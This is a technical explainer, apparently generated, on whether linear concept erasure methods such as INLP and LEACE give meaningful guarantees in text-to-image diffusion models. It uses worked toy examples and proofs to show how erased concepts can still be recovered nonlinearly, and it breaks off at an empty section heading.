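# Do the guarantees of linear concept erasure hold for image generators?

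## How does an image generator use a prompt, and what does it mean to erase a concept?

Concept erasure techniques remove information about one chosen property, called a concept and written Z, from a machine-learning model while disturbing the rest of the model as little as possible. The concept can be a person's gender, an artist's style, nudity, or anything else that a prompt or a picture has or lacks. Linear concept erasure methods such as INLP and LEACE edit the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent its inputs. LEACE comes with a proof that no linear classifier can detect the concept in the edited numbers. LEACE was tested on language models, but the same edit is possible in text-to-image models, which draw a picture from a written description, because they also turn the description into lists of numbers. Whether the proof is useful there depends on what the generator does with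 those numbers.

### Embeddings, classifiers and projections

An embedding is the vector, or sequence of vectors, that a model uses to represent a prompt or an image. The early versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released image generators, use 768 numbers for each piece of a prompt, according to *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023). The invented embeddings below have only two numbers each, which is enough to show what an erasure method does. Z is 1 when the prompt mentions a woman.

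| Prompt | Embedding | Z | First number minus 3 | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a woman in a kitchen | (4, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| a woman on a beach | (6, 3) | 1 | 3 | (0, 3) |
| a man in a kitchen | (0, 1) | 0 | −3 | (0, 1) |
| a man on a beach | (2, 3) | 0 | −1 | (0, 3) |

A classifier is a rule that predicts Z from an embedding. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant, and uses the sign of the result as its prediction. With weights 1 and 0 and the constant −3, it classifies all four prompts correctly, as the fourth column shows. In two dimensions, the boundary of a linear classifier is a straight line with one class on each side. Nonlinear classifiers can have curved boundaries. For example, by squaring the numbers first, a classifier can separate a clump of points from a ring of points around it,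 which no straight line can do. Neural networks are very flexible nonlinear classifiers.

The linear methods work with averages. Here the mean embedding is (5, 2) for the two prompts about women and (1, 2) for the two about men, so the classes differ on average only in the first number. To compute a number's covariance with Z, we multiply the number's deviation from its average by Z's deviation from its average for each prompt, then take the mean of the products. The covariance is 1 for the first number and 0 for the second, which reflects the same difference between the classes.

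Projection then removes a direction. For an embedding h and a direction w, the formula is

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which subtracts the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest alone. With w = (1, 0), the woman on the beach moves from (6, 3) to (0, 3). Kitchens and beaches remain distinct, while the women and the men now coincide. Four points in two dimensions are a kind case, though: in a real embedding the class means can coincide while the points themselves do not.

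Researchers also train classifiers on a network's internal numbers to find out what information those numbers carry. Such a classifier is called a probe, a name that comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), whose experiments showed that classes became easier to separate linearly at deeper layers. INLP repeatedly fits a probe and projects out what the probe finds.

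A probe's score is easy to over-interpret. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, pointed out that people train the probe separately from the model under study, so a successful probe shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a low score is also ambiguous, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it. This second ambiguity is the problem for erasure, because an image generator is much more complex than a linear probe and may be able to use information that the probe misses.

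### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion follows a design called latent diffusion, described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The model generates a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which is a small grid of numbers. A decoder network then rebuilds the full picture from this grid. Working on the small grid saves a great deal of computing.

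Given the prompt "a puppy on the grass", a text encoder splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs one vector, or embedding, per token. The encoder mixes information between positions, so the embedding for one word also carries traces of others. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *MACE* by replacing the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that closes the prompt. The generator still drew a puppy. Some models also compute a pooled embedding, a single vector for the whole prompt. SDXL, a larger successor in the Stable Diffusion family, does this, but versions 1.4 and 1.5 do not.

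The generator starts with a latent grid of pure random noise, which is set by a number called the random seed. A second network, the denoiser, estimates the noise in the grid, and the sampling procedure uses that estimate to produce a slightly cleaner grid. The generator repeats this step, and Podell and colleagues used 50 steps for their sample comparisons.

The prompt enters at every step, through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser. For each location in the grid, such a layer computes a query vector q from the unfinished image. For each token embedding cᵢ it computes a key and a value:

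kᵢ = W_K cᵢ  and  vᵢ = W_V cᵢ

where W_K and W_V are fixed matrices of learned weights. The product q·kᵢ, divided by the square root of the vectors' length, scores how relevant token i is to that location. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer outputs the average of the values under those weights. A patch where a muzzle is forming can in this way take most of its information from "puppy" and a patch below it from "grass". Keys and values are linear functions of the token embeddings. The softmax is nonlinear, and so is much of what follows it in the denoiser.

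One more operation strengthens the prompt's influence. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a denoiser with the conditioning information blanked out at random some of the time, so that a single network learned to work both with it and without it. At each sampling step the denoiser then makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty input, and the procedure combines them:

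ε_guided = (1 + w) ε(z, prompt) − w ε(z, empty)

Here z is the current noisy grid, ε is the denoiser's noise estimate and w is the guidance strength (a plain number, unrelated to the direction w above). Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, write the rule in the form that practitioners tend to use, with a scale s = 1 + w:

ε_guided = ε(z, empty) + s [ε(z, prompt) − ε(z, empty)]

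The term in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes. The SDXL comparisons use a scale of 8, which multiplies this difference by eight at every step. If a trace of an erased concept remains, any difference it makes is also multiplied by eight.

After the last step, the decoder converts the grid to pixels in a single pass. A new seed gives a new picture, so a prompt determines a probability distribution over pictures. Any claim about what a model draws must therefore be about how often it draws it.

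Newer generators replace cross-attention with joint attention. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, joins the text and image tokens into one sequence and lets each token attend to all the others. Most of today's leading models use this method, according to *TIDE* (2026). Linear maps still turn the text vectors into keys and values, as *Untwisting RoPE* (2026) describes for the Flux models. In the older design, every cross-attention layer receives the same token embeddings at every step, but under joint attention the text vectors change from block to block, a difference that *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) stresses. Because the text vectors also attend to the noisy image, they come to depend on the seed as well as the prompt.

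### Where an eraser can go

An eraser is a function that takes an embedding and returns one with less information about the concept. It can go in four places in a generator.

The pooled embedding is the simplest place to erase a concept because it is one vector per prompt, the form of data for which the LEACE theorem is stated. But the pooled vector keeps only coarse information about the text, so Stable Diffusion 3 also gives its denoiser the full token sequence. If an eraser acts on the pooled vector alone, the concept can still reach the denoiser through the token sequence, which is its main source of information about the prompt.

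Token embeddings are that main route. An eraser that acts on them has to handle the whole sequence, and the puppy experiment shows why editing only the word that names the concept is not enough. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead retrains the text encoder to produce altered embeddings.

A concept can also be erased one linear step later, in the keys and values. Some methods project the values during image generation and leave the network's weights unchanged. Others, such as the one in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), change W_K and W_V themselves, so the edit becomes part of the model and adds no computation during generation.

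The last place to apply an eraser is inside the denoiser, on its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. *LEACE* (2023) includes a procedure for doing this in language models, called concept scrubbing, which fits and applies an eraser at each layer in turn. In an image generator, the activations vary with the denoising step and the seed as well as the prompt, so the data for fitting the eraser are far more varied than a list of prompts.

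### Two aims under one name

In the LEACE paper, erasing a concept means removing features from an embedding. For Lu and colleagues, it means stopping the model from generating pictures of the concept, whatever phrase the user types. People who care about the pictures want two different things from erasure.

Some want the output to be unrelated to a concept, and the usual case is gender and occupation. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) audited four generations of Stable Diffusion with prompts for 20 occupations, generating 100 images for each occupation and model. Of the 8,000 images, 76.4 per cent showed men. Even for historically female occupations, 57.6 per cent did, and SDXL was more skewed than the older version 1.5. People who object to these figures want the word "doctor" to stop determining whether a man or a woman appears, not to remove either from the pictures. Usually they also want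 a roughly even split. That is a further requirement, because a model that drew 76 per cent men for every occupation would show no link between gender and occupation but would still draw mostly men. Gandikota and colleagues call this aim debiasing and set the even split as their target. They adjust the weights, count the genders or ethnicities in the resulting images, and repeat until the proportions are close to even.

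Others want the concept never to appear. The standard examples are nudity, a living artist's style and a real person's likeness. Lu and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produces explicit images although its developers trained it on a sanitised dataset, so cleaning the training data may not be enough. Filters on the finished pictures work as long as people can use the model only through a company's interface, but anyone who has the code and the weights can switch them off. Researchers are therefore interested in changing the model itself.

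Farashah and colleagues give this second aim a precise form. Let φ be a detector that outputs 1 if a picture shows the concept and 0 if it does not, and let P be a distribution of prompts. The "concept risk" of a model M is

R_P(M) = E[φ(M(p))], with p drawn from P

where the average runs over the random seeds as well as the prompts. Draw rate is a plainer name for this quantity: the probability of the concept event, which is the event that a generated picture shows the concept in the judgement of a stated detector. If 3 pictures in 1,000 show nudity, the estimated draw rate is 0.3 per cent. The figure means little without its P. A model can have a draw rate near zero on everyday prompts and a high one on prompts that an attacker has tuned to bring the concept back. A low rate is also cheap to achieve by wrecking the model, so Farashah and colleagues add a second requirement, that the edited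 model behave like the original on unrelated prompts, and they observe that the two requirements pull against each other.

One aim concerns the proportions of men and women among finished pictures, and the other concerns how often a certain kind of picture appears. The LEACE theorem, by contrast, is about linear rules applied to an embedding vector. The softmax, dozens of passes through a nonlinear denoiser, multiplication by the guidance scale, and a decoder all come between that vector and the picture. If no linear classifier can find a concept in a prompt's embedding, what follows about the pictures generated from it?

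## What do INLP and LEACE guarantee?

INLP builds up its edit to the embedding round by round, whereas LEACE calculates its edit in a single step from averages and covariances.

### INLP: train a classifier, delete what it uses, repeat

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP, short for iterative nullspace projection, and tested it mainly on gender. They wanted an edit after which no linear classifier could predict Z more accurately than a rule that ignores the embedding and always guesses the commonest label. The algorithm starts from a list of embeddings labelled with Z:

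1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z. Its weights form a vector w, or one vector per label if Z has more than two values.
2. Project every embedding onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors v for which w·v = 0. With a single w, this is the projection formula of the previous section.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings and project again. Stop when a new classifier does no better than the majority guess, or after a set number of rounds.

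Each new classifier's weights are perpendicular to those of all earlier classifiers, so the rounds combine into one projection that removes every direction found. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

Four new invented embeddings show why one round may not be enough. The second number is 1 for a beach and −1 for a kitchen. The first number is one more than the second if the prompt mentions a woman, and one less if it mentions a man.

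| Prompt | Embedding | Z | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a woman on a beach | (2, 1) | 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
| a man on a beach | (0, 1) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| a woman in a kitchen | (0, −1) | 1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| a man in a kitchen | (−2, −1) | 0 | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) |

Ravfogel and colleagues mostly used support vector machines, linear classifiers that separate the classes with the widest possible gap. Here the weights (1, −1) give the widest gap, because the first number minus the second is 1 for both women and −1 for both men. Projecting out that direction replaces both numbers with their average. But the women still average 0.5 in each coordinate and the men −0.5, and a classifier that answers "woman" whenever the first number exceeds 1 gets three of the four right. So INLP runs a second round, which removes the only direction left, erasing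 both the gender information and the difference between beaches and kitchens.

Real embeddings have far more dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues took GloVe embeddings, an older kind with one fixed vector per word, and selected the 7,500 most male-biased and the 7,500 most female-biased words. A support vector machine told the two groups apart with 100 per cent accuracy before INLP and 49.3 per cent after 35 rounds. Ten rounds of INLP lowered accuracy to 54.4 per cent, while removing ten directions that people had picked by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7 per cent. These embeddings therefore carry gender in many directions that people would be unlikely to pick by hand.

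The evidence that INLP has worked is that a classifier can no longer predict the erased concept. The number of rounds needed to reach that point depends on the data and the type of classifier, but in practice users decide in advance how many rounds to run.

### What linear guardedness means

Accuracy is awkward to use in proofs because it jumps whenever a point crosses the classifier's boundary. *LEACE* instead uses the classifier's score before taking its sign, f(h) = a·h + b, and a loss function that turns the score and the true label into a penalty. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two scores is never more than the average of the two penalties. The squared error, the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex, but a count of mistakes is not.

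An embedding linearly guards Z if, under every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess. For example, if 30 per cent of prompts mention a woman, the best constant guess under cross-entropy is a probability of 0.3 for every prompt. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) had earlier defined an embedding as guarded if it helps a chosen family of predictors by less than some small number ε. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses the same kind of quantity, a probe's improvement over the best constant guess, to score how strongly a network encodes a concept. Linear guardedness means that this improvement is exactly zero for a linear probe under every convex loss.

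*LEACE* proves that five conditions are equivalent:

1. No other embeddings would make Z harder to predict for linear predictors, under any convex loss. (This is the paper's formal definition.)
2. Under any convex loss, no linear predictor beats the best constant guess.
3. Every class has the same mean embedding.
4. Every number in the embedding has zero covariance with Z.
5. Every linear score has the same average in every class, a property known as statistical parity.

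The first two conditions are about infinitely many predictors and loss functions. The third requires only a comparison of averages.

To see why equal means are enough, take any linear predictor f(h) = a·h + b and look at one class at a time. Jensen's inequality extends the definition of convexity from two scores to any number of them: the average loss is at least the loss of the average score. Within class z, therefore,

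average of L(f(h), z) ≥ L(average of f(h), z) = L(a·μ_z + b, z)

where L is the loss and μ_z is the mean embedding of the class. The equality holds because f is linear, so the average of the scores is the score of the average. If all classes share one mean μ, the right-hand side becomes L(a·μ + b, z), which is the loss of a predictor that gives every embedding the same score, a·μ + b. Averaging over the classes shows that the linear predictor does no better than this constant, and so no better than the best constant.

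The converse needs only one loss function. Suppose that the means differ, and start from the best constant guess under cross-entropy. For a binary concept, the slope of the average loss with respect to the weights a, at a = 0, is −Cov(h, Z). If that covariance is not zero, a small step in its direction lowers the loss, and a linear predictor beats the constant. Conditions 3 and 4 amount to the same thing because, for a binary concept,

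Cov(h, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where p is the share of examples with Z = 1. In the table of the previous section, the class means differed by 4 in the first number and p was one half, which gives the covariance of 1 found there. Condition 5 follows from the linearity of f, and it implies condition 3 in turn because each number in the embedding is itself a linear score.

### From the condition to an eraser

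Write u for the vector Cov(h, Z). An affine eraser multiplies the embedding by a matrix and adds a constant vector: r(h) = Ah + b. Covariance ignores constants and passes through matrices, so

Cov(Ah + b, Z) = A Cov(h, Z) = Au

By condition 4, the edited embeddings linearly guard Z exactly when Au = 0. If Z has more than two values, u becomes a matrix with one column per value, and A must send every column to zero.

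This result explains INLP's trouble with the four prompts. Their class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so u points along (1, 0), while the classifier's weights point along (1, −1). INLP removes the direction that best separates the two classes, but guardedness requires removing the direction in which their means differ, which is generally not the same.

Many matrices satisfy Au = 0, including the matrix of zeros, which erases everything. LEACE is the choice that changes the embeddings least, as measured by the mean squared distance between h and r(h). It has three steps:

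1. Whiten. Subtract the mean μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the embedding's covariance matrix Σ. The resulting coordinates are uncorrelated with one another, and each has variance 1.
2. Project. In these coordinates the covariance with Z is the vector Σ^(−1/2)u. Remove that direction with an ordinary orthogonal projection.
3. Unwhiten. Multiply by Σ^(1/2) and add the mean back.

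Put together, the steps give the LEACE formula

r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto Σ^(−1/2)u. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

Whitening makes the best edit easy to find. If we rotate the whitened coordinates so that the first one, t₁, lies along Σ^(−1/2)u, only t₁ covaries with Z. Apart from its mean, each number in the original and edited embeddings is a weighted sum of these coordinates. Guardedness requires the weight on t₁ to be zero in the edited embedding. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared change is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. The smallest edit therefore drops t₁ and leaves the other weights unchanged. This holds for each number separately, so the answer stays the same if some numbers matter more than others. *LEACE* proves that a single formula minimises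 the mean squared change for every way of measuring length that comes from an inner product.

For a binary concept the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − [u·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / u·Σ⁻¹u] u

The numerator, u·Σ⁻¹(h − μ), is the least-squares prediction of Z from the embedding, minus the average prediction. In effect, LEACE estimates how much an embedding resembles one with Z = 1 and moves it back proportionally along the line joining the class means.

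### The four prompts again

The covariance matrix of the four embeddings is

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

so the first number has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Its square root is [[3, 1], [1, 2]]/√5, and the inverse of that is [[2, −1], [−1, 3]]/√5. Take the woman on the beach, at (2, 1). Whitening sends her to (3, 1)/√5, and it sends the direction (1, 0), along which the class means differ, to (2, −1)/√5. This direction happens to have length 1, and the whitened point extends exactly 1 unit along it. Removing that part leaves (1, 2)/√5, and unwhitening gives (1, 1). The same arithmetic sends any embedding (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂).

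The obvious alternative is an orthogonal projection along (1, 0), which also makes the class means equal. It sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂).

| Prompt | Embedding | LEACE | Squared change | Orthogonal projection | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a woman on a beach | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 4 |
| a man on a beach | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| a woman in a kitchen | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | (0, −1) | 0 |
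| a man in a kitchen | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | (0, −1) | 4 |

LEACE and orthogonal projection both guard Z, but LEACE changes the embedding less, with a mean squared change of 1 rather than 2. Orthogonal projection sets the first number to zero, whereas LEACE replaces it with its best linear prediction from the rest of the embedding. Here that prediction equals the second number, because the covariance of the two numbers and the variance of the second are both 1. The second number carries no information about gender, so the replacement restores only the part of the first number that depended on the scene.

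A projection is called oblique when, like this one, it slides points along the removed direction to somewhere other than the nearest point. The constant b in the formula keeps the average embedding in place. In the previous section's table, where the averages were not zero, LEACE would move both kitchen prompts to (2, 1) and both beach prompts to (4, 3), whereas the plain projection moved them to (0, 1) and (0, 3).

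The refill's drawback is that an oblique projection can lengthen a centred embedding, whereas an orthogonal one cannot. The embedding of the man on the beach, for example, grows from length 1 to length √2. When *LEACE* applied its eraser at every layer of language models, the embeddings in some of them grew until the output was no longer a number. *LEACE* fixed this by blending its eraser with an orthogonal one. The blend still guards the concept, because any mixture of two matrices that send u to zero also sends u to zero.

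### How the two methods compare on BERT

*LEACE* tested both methods on BERT, an early language model, with part of speech as the concept, divided into 18 categories such as noun and verb. INLP removed 18 dimensions in each of 20 rounds, for a total of 360 of the model's 768 dimensions. A newly trained classifier could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common category. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, the most it ever needs for 18 categories, because 18 category means can differ from their overall average in at most 17 independent directions.

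The size of the edit affected what the researchers could conclude. They erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well the model still filled in missing words. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did only mild damage until layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Someone using only INLP would have placed BERT's reliance on part of speech in the wrong part of the network, or at least could not have separated that reliance from the effect of losing hundreds of dimensions.

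The results for gender are similar. Both papers used a collection of short biographies labelled with gender and profession, and tested how accurately a linear classifier could predict profession from BERT's embeddings after gender was erased. Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP with 300 classifiers, which removed up to 300 directions, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent. LEACE removed one direction, and accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The comparison is rough because the starting accuracies differ slightly, but the difference in the number of directions removed is large.

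### Other erasers that meet the same condition

Mean Projection made class means equal before LEACE did. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues proposed it in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). For two classes, it orthogonally projects out the difference between the class means, which is the orthogonal projection in the table above. For n classes, it takes n − 1 projections. On the GloVe gender task, it needed one projection, while INLP needed 10 to 15.

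Haghighatkhah and colleagues also explained why INLP had seemed to improve the word vectors. On a standard test of word similarity, INLP raised the vectors' correlation with human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489, while Mean Projection left it at 0.373. But Mean Projection followed by projections along random directions produced the same improvement as INLP. INLP's gain therefore came from removing many directions of any kind and had nothing to do with gender.

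Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, described spectral attribute removal (SAL), which uses a matrix decomposition to find the directions that covary most with the concept and projects them out. If SAL removes all the directions with nonzero covariance, Au = 0 holds and it guards the concept. For a binary concept, SAL is identical to Mean Projection. Principal component analysis is a standard way of compressing data into fewer dimensions with as little error as possible. Fair PCA, from *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023), modifies it so that the compressed data are fair with respect to a demographic attribute. With suitable settings, Fair PCA also satisfies Au = 0, and researchers have since applied it to prompts for image generators. *LEACE* proved that all three methods guard the concept, which their inventors had not done.

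SPLINCE adds a second requirement. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, start from the problem that erasing one concept can damage another that goes with it, as when erasing gender makes professions harder to predict. Let y be the information to keep. SPLINCE looks for the smallest edit that satisfies both

Au = 0 and A Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y)

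so that the embedding's covariance with Z disappears while its covariance with y stays exactly as it was. No matrix can do both if the two covariance vectors point the same way. For the four prompts above, with the scene as y, SPLINCE and LEACE give the same eraser, because gender and scene are unrelated there. If most of the women were in kitchens, the two erasers would differ.

For a binary concept, Mean Projection, SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE all remove the same single direction, u, and differ only in where they put what is left. Holstege and colleagues prove that this choice makes no difference to a linear classifier trained afresh on the edited embeddings with no penalty on the size of its weights. Such a classifier can undo the difference by adjusting its weights, so it can predict from (x₂, x₂) anything it could predict from (0, x₂). *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026)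 confirmed this on embeddings of chest X-rays, where the AUROC of retrained linear classifiers never differed by more than 0.009 between SPLINCE and LEACE. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, and it is 0.5 for a score that carries no information.

A frozen network cannot adjust to the erasure, so if it has learned to read the scene from the first number, (x₂, x₂) still gives it information that (0, x₂) does not. The effect can be large. In *LEACE*, using the LEACE method to erase part of speech throughout the frozen language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while SAL, which has the same linear guarantee, raised it to 3.24. The denoiser of an image generator is usually frozen too, and when it is, two erasers with identical guarantees can produce different pictures.

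### The limits within the theorem

The theorem is about averages over a distribution, but in practice people estimate them from a sample. LEACE makes the class means exactly equal on that sample, but they will be slightly unequal on new data. He and colleagues observed both in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". They embedded the photographs with four image models and applied LEACE to 85 pairs of attributes, erasing one attribute in each pair. Linear probes trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time, as the theorem requires. On photographs of other people, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model.

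Sample size governs the leftover. In whitened units, where the embeddings vary by about one standard deviation in every direction, He and colleagues estimate the squared length of the remaining difference between the class means as

(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p))

for embeddings of d numbers, a sample of n examples and a share p of examples with the concept. The estimate assumes that the original difference was large compared with the sampling error. With 768 numbers per embedding, 10,000 examples and p = ½, the remaining difference is about 0.55 standard deviations. With 1,000 examples it is about 1.75. A rare concept is harder still: at p = 0.01, even 10,000 examples leave a difference of about 2.8. A probe has to find this leftover direction from data of its own, so it will recover less than these figures suggest. They do show that a guarantee of exactly zero on a list of a thousand prompts is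 compatible with a sizeable trace on the next thousand.

More data from the same source reduces this error, but it doesn't help if the source changes. Suppose that, after erasure, one number in the embedding is 1 for women on beaches and men in kitchens, and −1 for men on beaches and women in kitchens. If all four kinds of prompt are equally common, the number averages 0 for both genders, and a linear classifier can't use it to predict gender. If users then ask for beaches three times as often as kitchens, the average becomes 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men, and a linear classifier works again. Ravfogel and colleagues gave the same warning about INLP, which assumes that the data it is applied to come from the same distribution as its training data. That assumption is hard to satisfy for a public image generator, because users write whatever prompts they like.

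The restriction to convex losses also matters because it excludes accuracy. Take eight embeddings, each a single number. The four women have the values 1, 1, 1 and −3, and the four men have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average 0, so the number linearly guards gender. Yet the rule "positive means woman" is right for six of the eight. Under a convex loss, the large penalty for the two outliers cancels the gain on the other six, so logistic regression and least squares both end up with a weight of zero. Accuracy, by contrast, counts all mistakes equally, however large. Haghighatkhah and colleagues note that outliers can defeat Mean Projection in this way, and He and colleagues point out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the means are equal. So the claim that no linear classifier can detect the concept holds for classifiers judged by convex losses, which the usual training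 methods use, but a linear rule chosen for its accuracy can still detect it. For a concept measured on a continuous scale, such as age, *LEACE* proves the guarantee only for squared error.

The proof uses linearity to replace the average of the scores with the score of the average. This step can fail for a nonlinear function. For example, two sets of numbers can have the same average while their squares have different averages. Equal class means therefore don't limit what a nonlinear classifier can recover. Ravfogel and colleagues likewise said that INLP protects a concept only from linear classifiers.

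## Why can the concept still be read from what linear erasure leaves?

Linear erasure makes the average embeddings of the classes equal, but the classes can still differ in ways that an average doesn't capture. Also, even when an embedding alone reveals nothing about the concept, a classifier can sometimes recover the concept if it is also given other information about the prompt, such as the profession it mentions.

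### Equal averages can hide a perfect signal

In the invented embeddings below, the first number is 1 for prompts about women on beaches or men in kitchens, and −1 for prompts about men on beaches or women in kitchens. The second number is 1 for a beach and −1 for a kitchen.

| Prompt | Embedding | Z | Product of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a woman on a beach | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| a man on a beach | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |
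| a woman in a kitchen | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| a man in a kitchen | (1, −1) | 0 | −1 |

Z is 1 exactly when the two numbers have the same sign. The women's embeddings average (0, 0) and so do the men's, so gender is already linearly guarded. The covariance vector u is zero, which makes the projection Q zero too, so LEACE leaves every embedding unchanged. The sign of the product of the two numbers still gives the gender every time.

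A neural network doesn't even need to multiply. One of its standard building blocks, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The expression

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

equals 2 for both women and 0 for both men, so two ReLUs and an addition are enough to read the concept.

Real embeddings also keep much nonlinear information. For a binary concept, LEACE removes one dimension out of several hundred, and the classes can differ in all the others. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) repeated the GloVe gender test with a nonlinear classifier as well. Before erasure, a linear support vector machine and a nonlinear one both reached 100 per cent accuracy. After INLP, the linear one fell to 55 per cent, but the nonlinear one still reached 94 per cent. After RLACE, a linear method that trains its projection against a competing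 classifier, the figures were 54 and 93 per cent.

The same is true of photographs of faces. He and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the CelebA embeddings where linear probes did little better than chance after LEACE. It scored between 0.863 and 0.903 on photographs of people it had not seen. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) therefore aim to make the whole distribution of embeddings look the same for every class, which is a much stronger condition than equal means.

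### Why processing can bring a concept back

A later step can reveal information about Z that no linear classifier could detect before it. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which states that no function of an embedding can have more mutual information with Z than the embedding itself. Mutual information measures how much the embedding would help a predictor of unlimited power, so the inequality doesn't limit how much a later step can help a linear classifier.

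Suppose a processing step t turns the embedding h into t(h), and a predictor f then predicts Z from t(h). Running t and then f is also a way to predict Z from h. If every predictor is allowed, this combination is allowed too, so h must be at least as useful as t(h) for predicting Z. If only linear predictors are allowed, f may be linear while the combination is not, so h may be less useful than t(h). In the table above, t computes the product and f reads its sign.

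Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure of information for predictors of limited power. For a family V of predictors, it is

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

where H_V(Z) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in V achieves without seeing the embedding, and H_V(Z | h) is the lowest it achieves with it. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, computation can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it contains everything that the plain text does, but nobody with realistic computing power can learn much from it until someone decrypts it. For the four prompts and linear predictors, the measure is 0 bits before the multiplication and 1 bit afterwards, which is the most that a binary concept allows.

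The usual argument for erasure, made in *LEACE*, is that a model can't use a concept if no classifier in some family can predict it better than a constant guess, provided that the family is expressive enough compared with the model. Linear classifiers are far less expressive than an image generator's denoiser, so their failure doesn't show that the denoiser can't use the concept. Full statistical independence would show this, because no processing can extract information that isn't there.

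### How little processing it takes

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* studies a very small processing step, a linear classifier trained on the erased embeddings for an unrelated task such as predicting a profession. The paper tests whether the person's gender can be guessed from the label this classifier outputs.

The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the label can't leak the concept if the classifier has only two labels. The only informative ways to guess gender from a yes-or-no label are to guess "woman" for yes and "man" for no, or the reverse. Either way, the guess depends only on the sign of a linear score of the embedding. So if the label predicted gender, a linear rule applied to the embedding would too, and the embedding would not have been guarded.

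But the theorem assumes more than LEACE guarantees. It requires the embedding to be guarded against predictors that output one of two fixed probabilities, depending on the sign of a linear score. This is close to requiring that no linear rule be more accurate than the majority guess, which equal means don't ensure, as the eight embeddings in the previous section showed. The paper also gives a version for accuracy, in which women and men are equally common. If no linear rule then beats the majority guess by more than ε, the frequencies of the two labels among women and among men differ by at most 4ε in total.

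With more than two labels, the protection can fail completely. Suppose that a softmax classifier has four labels, with the weight vectors

α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1)

where α is a positive number. The woman on the beach, at (1, 1), gets the scores 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, softmax turns these into a probability of 99.5 per cent for the first label. Each of the other prompts gets its own label in the same way, and the first and third labels always mean a woman. The scores are linear functions of the embedding, so women and men have the same average on each of them. The gender comes out only when softmax picks the largest.

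The paper proves more generally that if flat cuts divide the embedding space into regions that each contain only women or only men, then some softmax classifier with enough labels reveals as close to the full 1 bit of gender information as one likes. The researchers also tested this on BERT embeddings of biographies, using RLACE to erase gender. Classifiers with 4 to 8 labels recovered gender almost perfectly, but the researchers had trained them to reveal it. Two-label classifiers trained only to tell professions apart leaked far less.

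*LEACE* acknowledges the leak in a footnote and correctly notes that a classifier stacked on a softmax is no longer linear. But an image generator with cross-attention applies a softmax to linear scores of the edited embedding as one of its first steps.

### When the rest of the prompt gives the concept away

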